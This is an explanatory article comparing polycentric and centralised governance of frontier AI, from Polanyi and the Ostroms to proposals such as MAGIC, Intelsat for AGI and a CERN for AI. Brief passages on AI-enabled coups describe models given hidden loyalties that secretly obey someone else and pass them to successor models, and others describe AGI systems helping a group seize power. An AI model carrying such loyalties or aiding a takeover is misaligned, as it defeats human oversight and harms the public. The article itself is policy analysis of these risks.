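# Pluralistic and self-organising governance of advanced AI development

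## What governing AI from many centres means

The governance of advanced AI covers the rules, institutions and practices that determine who may build the most capable AI systems, on what terms, and who can stop them. People in the field disagree about how concentrated that power should be. Centralised governance gives one body the final say over development or its rules. Polycentric governance leaves decisions with several partly independent bodies with overlapping remits. These bodies adjust to one another, and none controls all the others. A centre is any body that can make and enforce some decisions about AI on its own authority, such as a ministry, a court or a company board.

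People arguing about centralisation often conflate three separate questions: how many organisations build frontier AI (models at or near the limit of current capability), how many bodies make rules for those builders, and how each builder divides authority among its own people. Someone may want a single regulator for a dozen companies, or a single laboratory overseen by ten governments. Under either arrangement, a company may let its chief executive decide everything, give a safety team a veto, or adopt self-management, which replaces the standing chain of command with set procedures for who decides what.

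| Builders | Rule-makers | Authority inside the builder | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | A single chain of command | A national project that one agency both funds and polices |
| One | Many | Directors from several states share decisions | An international laboratory that every member state can inspect |
| Many | One | A chief executive decides in each company | Private labs that all need a licence from the same agency |
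| Many | Many | Varies from company to company | Rival labs that answer to several governments and courts |

A reader could shuffle the entries in the third column among the rows without contradiction. Some familiar positions cover only part of the table. Plural AI, the view that capable AI should come from many developers and be widely available, is a position on who builds AI and leaves open who makes the rules. A singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that no rival can check, is the extreme of concentration, and a world with one AI regulator could still be far from that.

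In early December 2026 the world is in the bottom row. The strongest publicly available models come from three American frontier labs, the companies that train such systems. Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Google makes Gemini. Meta and Microsoft also build their own models. The best models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can run and alter) come from Chinese labs, including Moonshot, and are some months behind. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, while states such as California act against labs on their own authority. The European Union has its AI Act, China regulates its own developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models. No single body has final authority over all of these.

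### A defence of free science

The theory behind polycentric governance began as an argument about whether research should be centrally directed. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs, 1997) traces it to a 1941 essay by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi was responding to a British movement that wanted research directed towards social needs. He thought central direction would bring science almost to a halt, and he developed his reasons over the next decade.

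Polanyi's best-known illustration, in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), is of someone who hires helpers to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle in a hurry. Giving each helper a duplicate set gains almost nothing, because they all repeat the same work. Dividing the pieces among them is no better, as Polanyi added when he retold the story in *The Republic of Science* (1962), because few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. Putting everyone round the same puzzle, in sight of one another, works because whenever one helper fits a piece, the others see what has become possible and choose their next move accordingly. If a director takes charge of every move, the helpers have to wait for instructions and the team works at the speed of one person.

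Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment and regarded the market as a special case of it, in which buyers and sellers adjust to prices as scientists adjust to published results. He stated two conditions for it to work. People must be able to judge readily whether each new step is correct, and news of each step must reach everyone else quickly enough to shape what they do next. Frontier labs meet the second condition poorly because they compete and keep much of their best work to themselves.

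Polanyi's jigsaw example proves less than he wanted, because its director dictates every move and few real authorities try to do that. Jacobs reports Polanyi's calculation that central control of 100,000 businesses would cut the overall rate of production to one part in 100,000, which follows only if nobody below the top decides anything. A regulator that forbids a few dangerous experiments and otherwise leaves researchers alone doesn't exercise that kind of control. Polanyi himself allowed that planning is usually the more efficient way to order a small number of units. There are only a handful of frontier labs, though many researchers work in them.

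In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi described scientists policing one another through refereeing, appointments and grants. No one can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlaps spread common standards from astronomy to medicine. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing astonishing amounts of energy to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the work, but they did not believe it and ignored it without anyone ordering them to. Self-organising governance of this kind, in which the participants work out rules and roles for themselves, can bind people tightly. Jacobs wonders how spontaneous such an order really is when a few influential scientists control posts and money, an early form of the complaint that polycentric systems hide power.

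### Los Angeles and the case against Gargantua

Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist, applied the idea to government with the economist Charles Tiebout and the political scientist Robert Warren. Reformers at the time generally thought that big American cities such as Los Angeles, with their many overlapping municipalities, counties and special districts, were chaotic. They proposed merging these bodies into one metropolitan government, sometimes called "Gargantua". *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) replied that the existing arrangement might be a working system. It used "polycentric" for "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Whether such centres form a system has to be established by observation, and the paper said it depends on whether they take account of one another as rivals, make contracts and joint ventures, and have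 somewhere to take their disputes.

They offered four tests for the right size of a public body. Its boundaries should include what it is trying to control. It should be large enough to work efficiently. The people its decisions affect should have a say in them, and local citizens should be able to decide for themselves how to organise. These tests conflict, and no single size satisfies them all for every service. Pasadena could do nothing about its smog, because the smoggy air covered most of southern California. Responsibility moved to county districts and then, increasingly, to the state. A playground needs a much smaller public body, because the voters of a city of three million should not decide its details.

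Part of their answer was to separate providing a service from producing it. Under the Lakewood Plan, named after a city incorporated in 1954, small cities around Los Angeles bought services from the county, from neighbours or from private firms. The county even set a price for one police car on continuous patrol. A small city could thus get the benefits of a large producer and still decide for itself what to buy. It could also change supplier, and a resident who disliked the result could move to the next town. Both are forms of exit, which means holding a centre to account by leaving it for another centre or for independence.

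Competition of this kind works only when a service's effects stay within the borders of the place providing it, as Ostrom and colleagues acknowledged. A town that makes its factories clean up bears the full cost while its neighbours share the cleaner air, so each town excuses its own failure to act by pointing to the others. For such cases, Ostrom and colleagues wanted everyone affected to be included in the decision, with enforceable sanctions if necessary. Southern California's water agencies, which drew on the same underground basins, settled their claims in the state courts. Los Angeles used its new aqueduct to make adjoining areas give up their independence in return for water. This provoked enough opposition to block later schemes that lacked consent, and the next major aqueduct, from the Colorado River, came through a coalition of cities.

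The dangers people fear most from advanced AI are more like the smog than the playground, because a badly built model can harm people who never chose it and live under another government. The water agencies were subject to state courts that could compel an answer, but frontier labs in different countries have no equivalent above them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren did not claim that many centres are generally better than one. They thought Gargantua, a single metropolitan government, suited harbours, airports and mass transit, but doubted that it would serve small publics any more easily than a scattered system would serve large ones.

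### Police departments and irrigation canals

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a political scientist at Indiana University, spent the following decades testing these ideas and received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009. In the 1970s she and her colleagues examined the claim that merging police forces would bring economies of scale. They compared small departments with large centralised ones serving similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, using several measures of performance, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The large department did not do better in any of these cases.

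A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that the most efficient number of police providers depended on the service. For direct services such as patrol, departments seldom duplicated each other's work for the same citizens, and the most efficient departments got more output from given resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For radio communication and criminal laboratory analysis, efficiency was higher where a small number of producers served everyone. So the best arrangement combined many patrol forces with a few shared laboratories. By analogy, costly technical work in AI regulation, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, might belong in fewer hands than the decisions that rely on it, though the police studies did not test this.

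Ostrom then turned to common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. The usual prediction was that users would ruin these resources unless a government took charge or someone owned them outright. Nepal offered a good test because farmers had built and ran many irrigation systems there, while government agencies ran others. Her group coded existing case studies using a common set of variables, visited sites to fill the gaps, and added new cases. Her colleague Wai Fung Lam then compared the two kinds of system on their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the tail end of the canals in different seasons, and the productivity of the land. After he allowed for environmental differences, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three. A later analysis of 229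 systems confirmed the result.

Nobody assigned canals to farmers or agencies at random, so some unmeasured difference between the sites may account for part of the gap. But the way the farmers worked is also a plausible reason for it. They met every year and talked often in between, made their own agreements, appointed monitors and punished people who broke the rules. The evidence from forests is less one-sided. Among 163 forests in several countries, those with legal protection were no denser than the others. A separate comparison of 178 groups of forest users found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring, which suggests that formal ownership mattered less than monitoring.

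Laboratory experiments helped separate the causes. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker had groups of eight people divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less per token as the group invested more. Standard theory predicted that each group would put 64 tokens into the shared pool, when 36 would have earned them considerably more. Players who could not talk invested even more than predicted. When they could talk face to face, returns rose sharply, although nothing enforced their promises. Players who could fine one another but not talk punished so much that the fines cancelled out the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines reached 90 per cent of the best possible return.

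A version in Colombian villages compared discussion with regulation. People in five villages discussed how much time each should spend harvesting a forest. Villagers in five others faced an official limit, set at the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Those under the official limit harvested more than those who talked. This is evidence against weakly enforced outside rules, but it doesn't show how villagers would have behaved if inspected every round.

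### Eight design principles and their test

Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that made shared resources last, but rules that worked in one place failed in another, so she looked for broader regularities. In 1990 she listed eight design principles common to long-lived systems and missing from failed ones. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested these principles against 77 separate cases drawn from 91 later studies. They counted a case as support for a principle if the community succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it. They split three of the principles in two, so some rows below have two figures.

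| Principle, in plain words | Supporting cases for each case against |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource, and where the resource begins and ends | 5.3 for users; 2.2 for the resource |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they put in | 5.0 for local fit; 10.0 for proportion |
| 3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them | 2.8 |
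| 4. Someone keeps watch, and the watchers are users themselves or answer to them | 3.8 for keeping watch; 11.7 for answering to users |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 2.3 |
| 6. People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home | 3.2 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 2.2 |
| 8. In larger systems, smaller bodies sit inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks | 2.0 |

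Each of Ostrom's principles had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The evidence was most striking for monitors who answer to the users. Among communities with evidence on this point, 27 of 29 successes had such monitors, compared with one of nine failures. Nesting, the principle closest to polycentric governance as a whole, had the weakest support and was the only one whose link with success was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Of the 20 failures with evidence on nesting, 13 also had nested institutions. Arguments that cite Ostrom in favour of many layers of AI oversight therefore rely on the least supported of her principles.

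Across the 91 studies, support averaged 3.73 on a scale from one to five. The nine purely theoretical papers averaged 2.33, well below the field studies, so most of the criticism came from theoretical work. These results call for some caution because Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's own university and she commented on their manuscript. Many case studies also didn't cover every principle, so the count for each principle comes from a different set of 22 to 63 cases. Cause and effect can also be reversed. In one Indian study, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble.

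The larger doubt is whether the principles hold for bigger systems. The review covered communities managing a local resource and left this question open. It described several principles as plausible at higher levels, including fair sharing of costs and ways to resolve conflict. It also agreed with critics that the list is incomplete. Singleton and Taylor, for example, argued that the successful villages shared something more basic: each was a community whose members knew they could hurt one another.

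### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Ostrom's successful cases vary, but the people in them generally knew who the other users were, could see the state of the resource they shared, expected to deal with each other again, and could survive a mistake. Frontier AI partly fits this description.

Governing AI from many centres works best when the users are known. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they know each other well. But once a developer releases a model's weights, the users are no longer a known group, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and change copies, and nobody keeps a list of who has.

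Visibility is harder to achieve in AI, partly because it is unclear what the shared resource is. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's principles to data, computing power and models, arguing that even files anyone can copy need people to host, document and maintain them. This makes good sense for the cooperatives and public computing schemes that already pool these resources. But rival labs can together damage everyone else's safety, which cannot be observed directly. A farmer at the end of a canal can see that someone upstream has taken too much water, whereas a lab's competitors, and often its government, learn what a new model can do only if the lab tests it properly and tells them.

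The same few labs and governments deal with each other repeatedly, which ought to favour cooperation. But villagers had many seasons to build trust, while labs now release new models within weeks or months of the last. A company or state also has less reason to protect its reputation for future dealings if it believes that the first to reach some level of capability will pull permanently ahead. Rival labs may be mutually vulnerable in the way Singleton and Taylor had in mind, since a disaster at one could bring regulation on all of them, but it is unclear how strongly their managers feel this.

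The fit is most uneven when it comes to survivable mistakes. People have been able to repair and learn from most failures of AI systems so far. For such failures, the Nepalese farmers are a decent guide: they watch closely, start with a small penalty, raise it for repeat offenders, and change the rule if it keeps failing. But those who worry most about advanced AI have in mind accidents such as a system escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic. Escalating penalties are no use against an accident that can happen only once. The first violation has to be prevented, and the evidence from canals, fisheries and patrol cars offers little guidance on how to do that.

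## The case for one project or one international authority

Some accidents would leave no chance to recover, so people who want AI development placed under one body want someone to be able to stop a dangerous experiment beforehand. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, apply this reasoning to training AI models. They think audits of finished models come too late, because a system may become much more capable during training. They want constant oversight of training and the means to abort a run that shows signs of danger. Under their plan, a consortium of states would be the only body in the world allowed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match or outperform people at most valuable work.

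### Why one developer might be safer

The argument begins with competition. Precautions often make a system less useful. A model without internet access is easier to contain, for instance, but customers would rather have one that can browse and send messages. Hausenloy and colleagues call this loss of usefulness a "safety tax" and expect unsafe systems to win wherever developers compete. A lab that takes precautions alone falls behind, even if the managers of every lab would prefer that all of them took precautions. Formal models of racing support this only under certain assumptions, but the same mechanism gave the towns around Los Angeles a reason not to reduce their smog.

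A developer far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage bases his case for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, largely on this point. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks companies with similar capabilities don't have that time. A small rival to a project with a wide lead would also have no reason to cut corners, because it could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

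The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar case in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He is most concerned with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks being able to pause during such a period, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable.

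A project one year ahead of its nearest rival can pause for up to a year in total before it loses its lead. Brundage accepts that the number and competence of outsiders would limit how long the project could slow down. To build a longer lead, MacAskill would have the project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over stopping and starting.

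The bargain is good only if the people in charge actually stop. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and governments that have spent that much will want results. Hausenloy and colleagues say their consortium would halt if it could not prove its models safe, and MacAskill's draft treaty requires a policy on when to scale up, but in both cases the project would enforce its own rules.

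Security is another reason to concentrate the work, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Brundage describes today's AI data centres as either big and insecure or small and secure, and wants companies and governments to pool their efforts to build ones that are both big and secure. He points out that the best security engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC on one neutral site, possibly in Singapore, with no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, face prison for leaks and promise not to do similar work after leaving.

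But if everything is in one place, a single theft can take all of it. An international project also gives more people access than a purely American one would, which Forethought counts as a disadvantage. Brundage would divide knowledge of algorithms among teams to limit the damage any one leaker could do, though he worries that this might make the project harder for outsiders to trust. Dividing the knowledge would also slow the research, much as separate rooms would have slowed Polanyi's jigsaw helpers. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, although it would be somewhat less secure and harder to control.

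The last part of the argument is that a single authority can forbid a profitable line of research to all companies at once, whereas no company will give it up while its rivals carry on. *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the MAGIC plan, therefore combines the consortium with a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone else may use. The consortium's researchers could then study dangerous systems without having to race. Computing power is convenient to cap because chips are physical objects, few organisations can gather enough of them, and cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. As algorithms improve, though, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the cap over time, which would restrict more and more people.

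A ban does not require a monopoly, because an authority that can stop everyone from training above some limit can also order several licensed labs to pause together. No lab would then need a head start to slow down. If the authority cannot enforce the limit, a single project has to rely on its lead over competitors. The case for having one developer is therefore strongest where international enforcement is weak but a group of states can still outspend everyone else. Opinion is divided even at Forethought, where Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several and tentatively preferred several.

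### Three designs compared

MacAskill calls his design "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The table compares it with MAGIC and the CERN for AI. Training limits are in floating-point operations, which are individual arithmetic steps.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state that signs the treaty | Nine founding states; others, including China, may buy in, as may companies | A few companies and countries at first; eventually, Brundage hopes, every country |
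| Monopoly | Complete above a limit of about 10^24 operations | Members need permission above 10^27 operations; outsiders who go ahead without it lose AI trade | None in law at first; the project takes the lead by pooling resources |
| Voting | Not specified | By share of investment, with 52 per cent for the United States | Left open; bigger decisions would need wider agreement |
| Exit | Not specified | No withdrawal clause, but the arrangement is temporary | Left open; members raise their stakes gradually |

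MAGIC is the most centralised of these designs and the least developed as an institution. Its limit is a thousand times lower than MacAskill's, and by most estimates GPT-4, the leading model when the proposal appeared, was well above that limit. Hausenloy and colleagues hope to attract states by sharing the benefits, beginning with scientific advances such as new medicines, and by giving countries without an AI industry some influence over its direction. They also say that, for security, the most advanced research may have to be limited to a few countries, even if many join the ban. A small state would then depend on those few to tell it what the laboratory was doing. The proposal has no voting rules, so it is hard to know how much influence such a state would have.

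The founding members MacAskill proposes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join. Private companies would do the technical work under contract. MacAskill admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

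Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles to build into it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of five other founders.

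The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal keeps the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' agreement. Companies that buy equity get no votes, so at most 77 points of equity carry votes while the 23 per cent is unsold or in company hands. If the treaty counts only equity that carries votes, the United States' 52 points would give it 67.5 per cent of the vote, and it could take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The draft also omits two of the proposal's physical safeguards: kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding state could use, and encryption that splits the model weights among the founders so that no one can use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree. MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so these gaps may be oversights, but they still show how much of the check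 on American power depends on a few clauses.

The CERN for AI would grow in small steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. They would work together first on secure chips and data centres, then safety research, and only after that more capable models. Brundage wants to separate where the technology is housed from who decides what happens to it. He suggests having randomly chosen citizens make some decisions, partly because a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the shared one.

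Exit is harder under these designs than it was for the towns around Los Angeles. A state that left MAGIC would have no other project to join, because the plan is meant to prevent any others from existing. Members of the CERN for AI could leave easily in the early rounds, but leaving would be much harder once they had handed over their algorithms and best engineers. The need to prevent defection weakens the threat of exit, one of the usual ways of holding a public body to account, so accountability has to depend more on voting rules and internal checks.

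Countries can pool resources without creating a monopoly. Uppsala University (2026) presents a plan for mid-sized economies to combine their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. They would not have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind, but the plan would add a competitor to the race.

### The first AGI project as a world government

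Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why so much might depend on who runs the project. If developers can make an AGI do what they intend, someone has to decide which principles it should follow and who settles the cases those principles leave unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and any systems it built. If an intelligence explosion followed, those systems might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board would then be a singleton that nobody had voted to create. It might choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

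The Forethought note calls this scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion is. The type of organisation matters too. A private company is the least likely to rule, because its government has far greater force and can take the company over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain, because it would have more military power, fewer adversaries and possibly the whole chip supply chain.

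The arrangement that Forethought favours is also the one most likely to become a world government. Forethought argues that if such a government is going to emerge, the worst outcome is rule by one person, and that several governments with real control can resist if one of them turns authoritarian. A company's board offers less protection, because a chief executive with control of the AGI might outwit the directors or ignore them. Forethought also expects the state to take over a private project eventually, probably in haste and without involving other countries.

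Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that represents everyone, partly because the coalition is more feasible. The United States would have to give up much more power to a global democracy. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. By this measure, leaving out most of humanity is a small loss. The people left out would probably disagree, and some of them live in states with nuclear weapons.

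Forethought wants each country's voting weight fixed in advance because AGI might make it possible to create huge numbers of digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, a country could then seize power by multiplying its population. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, like Intelsat's first one, because nobody knows how to design a good world government and people may do better after more thought and with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on whether AGI has arrived.

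Such a deadline is a sensible precaution, but it is weakest in the scenario that motivates it, because no outside court or army could make a project capable of dominating the world renegotiate on time. The deadline would be enforceable only if the members kept enough power over one another, which again depends on safeguards such as divided weights and kill switches.

### The threat of sabotage

Other states may try to stop the project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) raises this objection to calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before China does. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It argues that China would be at the mercy of the United States if the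 project succeeded, and would suffer with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system. China would therefore have good reason to stop the project early, and the United States would have the same reason if China moved first.

A rival could escalate from spying to covert interference with training runs, then to cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally to bombing them. Large data centres are difficult to hide or protect. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the great powers' position. They want states to make it more stable, for example by agreeing on which actions would provoke which response. In their view, several states would keep one another in check and none would get a monopoly.

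This is a serious problem for the idea of breathing room, because the lead that allows a project to slow down also gives its rivals a reason to attack before the lead grows. But deterrence by sabotage is difficult too, because a bid for dominance is harder to recognise than a missile launch. It may look like an ordinary training run, and a decisive improvement in algorithms may not be visible from outside at all.

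Advocates of an international project can reply that the objection applies mainly to one country acting alone. Forethought accepts that fear of a world government makes theft, reckless racing and military strikes more likely, and proposes to give outsiders more to lose. Under MacAskill's draft, countries that refrain from large training runs and from attacks would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Brundage relies more on openness and gradual growth, so that no single step puts any participant at great risk. MAGIC answers the objection most directly, since its designers want both the United States and China to join.

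Outsiders may not believe the promises, which is the weak point. They would have to give up their own attempts now in return for good treatment later from a coalition that could by then do as it liked. The kill switches in MacAskill's proposal would reassure Canada or Japan, but not Russia. MAGIC avoids this problem only if Washington and Beijing agree to share the most important technology either of them has, a harder bargain than most arms treaties have required. The threat of sabotage may still help bring about a coalition. MacAskill lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats other countries could make if the United States went ahead alone.

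### What governments have asked for

Governments have so far asked for much less than any of these designs would require. The most ambitious text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September. Finland and Norway led it, and leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The Slovak news site Teraz.sk reported in *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) that about 30 countries had signed by early November. The signatories want companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

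The call's request for central authority is that members of the United Nations "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The powers listed would allow the institution to call a meeting about a dangerous training run but not to stop the run. The call does not propose a shared laboratory, a monopoly or a worldwide licence.

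On 9 November six states, including France and Canada, signed a further declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of results. Oversight stays with national authorities. The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is close to the reasoning behind polycentric governance.

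Britain's proposal also would not create a new authority. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check their work, and that AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish standards for discussion and has offered its expertise to other countries. The proposal gives no international body the power to license a developer, inspect one without its consent or shut down a model.

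Some campaigners want much tougher rules without asking for a world authority to enforce them. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he wants every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself and bar companies that do not comply from its market. Many governments would each enforce the same prohibition, and it would work only if the countries where the labs operate took part.

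Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, and that same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's institute. This is a particular obstacle to MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside but suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin by banning large training runs nationally and then turn those bans into a treaty.

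## The case for many developers and widely held AI

Many defenders of plural AI share Forethought's worry that the first AGI project might end up governing the world. They would rather live with several labs, some of them careless, than with one that nobody can overrule. But they hold this position for different reasons, which support different policies. Those who fear tyranny want power divided among several groups, while those who think people will always disagree about how to live want AI that different communities can shape, which a single company could in principle supply.

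### Rulers who no longer need other people

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researchers who tentatively preferred several AGI projects to one, wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden. The paper argues that AI could let a very small group take power and keep it. Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, leak or work slowly, and some coups have failed because enough of them did. Even an established dictator has to keep many of these people content. If AI systems can do their work, a would-be ruler no longer has to win them over.

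Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly deploy military systems that obey him personally instead of the law. A developer might give its models a hidden loyalty, so that an army relies on systems that secretly obey someone else. Those models might then pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a few people might keep to themselves AI abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy that nobody else can match.

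Having several labs at about the same level helps most with that last danger, because others would then have comparable tools. It does less to prevent hidden loyalties, since ten labs would put more people in a position to plant them. Each government can also still turn its own systems on its own citizens. The remedies for these problems are outside inspection, rules that stop models from helping with a coup, and shared control inside the lab, all of which a single international project could adopt.

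Even if the leaders of such a project meant well, it would still be troubling for one group to suddenly gain power over everyone else. People are free to refuse a company that grows by selling things they want, or a movement that grows by persuasion, but they could not refuse a project able to overpower every state. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. By that definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and a benevolent project would put most of humanity in a similar position.

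Good intentions may not last either. People behave decently partly because they depend on others with roughly equal power, who can scold them, refuse to help or leave. Nobody knows how to make a person reliably good, but society works tolerably well anyway because these pressures seldom stop. A group that no longer depends on anyone no longer faces these pressures. The prospect of so much power would also attract people who want it for its own sake.

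A few rival projects would restore some of the pressure, although so few companies or states could collude. As a compromise, a single project could train the strongest model and license many companies to adapt and sell it. That would spread the business among more companies, but the project could still cut any of them off. Someone could accept all these worries and still think a single project is the least bad option, because rivals might never agree on high safety standards. The worries would then matter when deciding how to write the project's constitution and whom to trust with it.

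Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and novelist, thinks history has already shown that widely held AI is the better choice. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a Singleton world, which is safe only if the first people to build superintelligence make no mistakes in designing it, with a Plural world, in which nearly everyone has powerful AI and people keep one another in check. Naam expects accidents and crimes in the Plural world, but he thinks plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for their people's welfare and freedom. He blames concentrated power for some of the last century's greatest catastrophes. The subject is personal for Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and came to the United States at three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only when he could read uncensored books in America.

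Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want central control. He argues that their fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while the fear of tyranny is based on more than a century of history. This decides much of the argument in advance, because if a danger appears only when machines surpass people, there can be no historical record of it beforehand, and no one would survive an extinction to record it.

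In an interview with the website Superalignment, which Naam (2026) republished as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam said he would reconsider his position if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". MAGIC's proponents believe this about the systems they want to confine. They and Naam could agree about dictators but disagree about how much damage one badly made system could do on its own.

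### People who will go on disagreeing

Even honest developers have to decide what a powerful AI should value. In a well-known 2004 proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The proposal makes most sense if people's wishes would largely converge under those conditions.

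Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace and still get a consistent geometry, one that describes a curved surface instead of a flat one. They then drop the axiom and ask what AI safety would look like without it. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own.

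Leibo and colleagues have evidence for dropping it. Many moral and political disagreements persist when people have more education, more information and more time to think. People also learn most of their society's rules without knowing their purpose. They can't easily tell the rules that make cooperation possible from the merely customary ones, because their neighbours punish breaches of both in the same way. Leibo and colleagues conclude from this that even standards of evidence are local norms, and that the line between fact and opinion is much less useful than it looks.

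The case for plural AI doesn't need to go so far. Two communities can disagree forever about fairness or piety and still agree on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Any joint rule about dangerous models depends on that kind of agreement. Leibo and colleagues themselves distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible ways of life.

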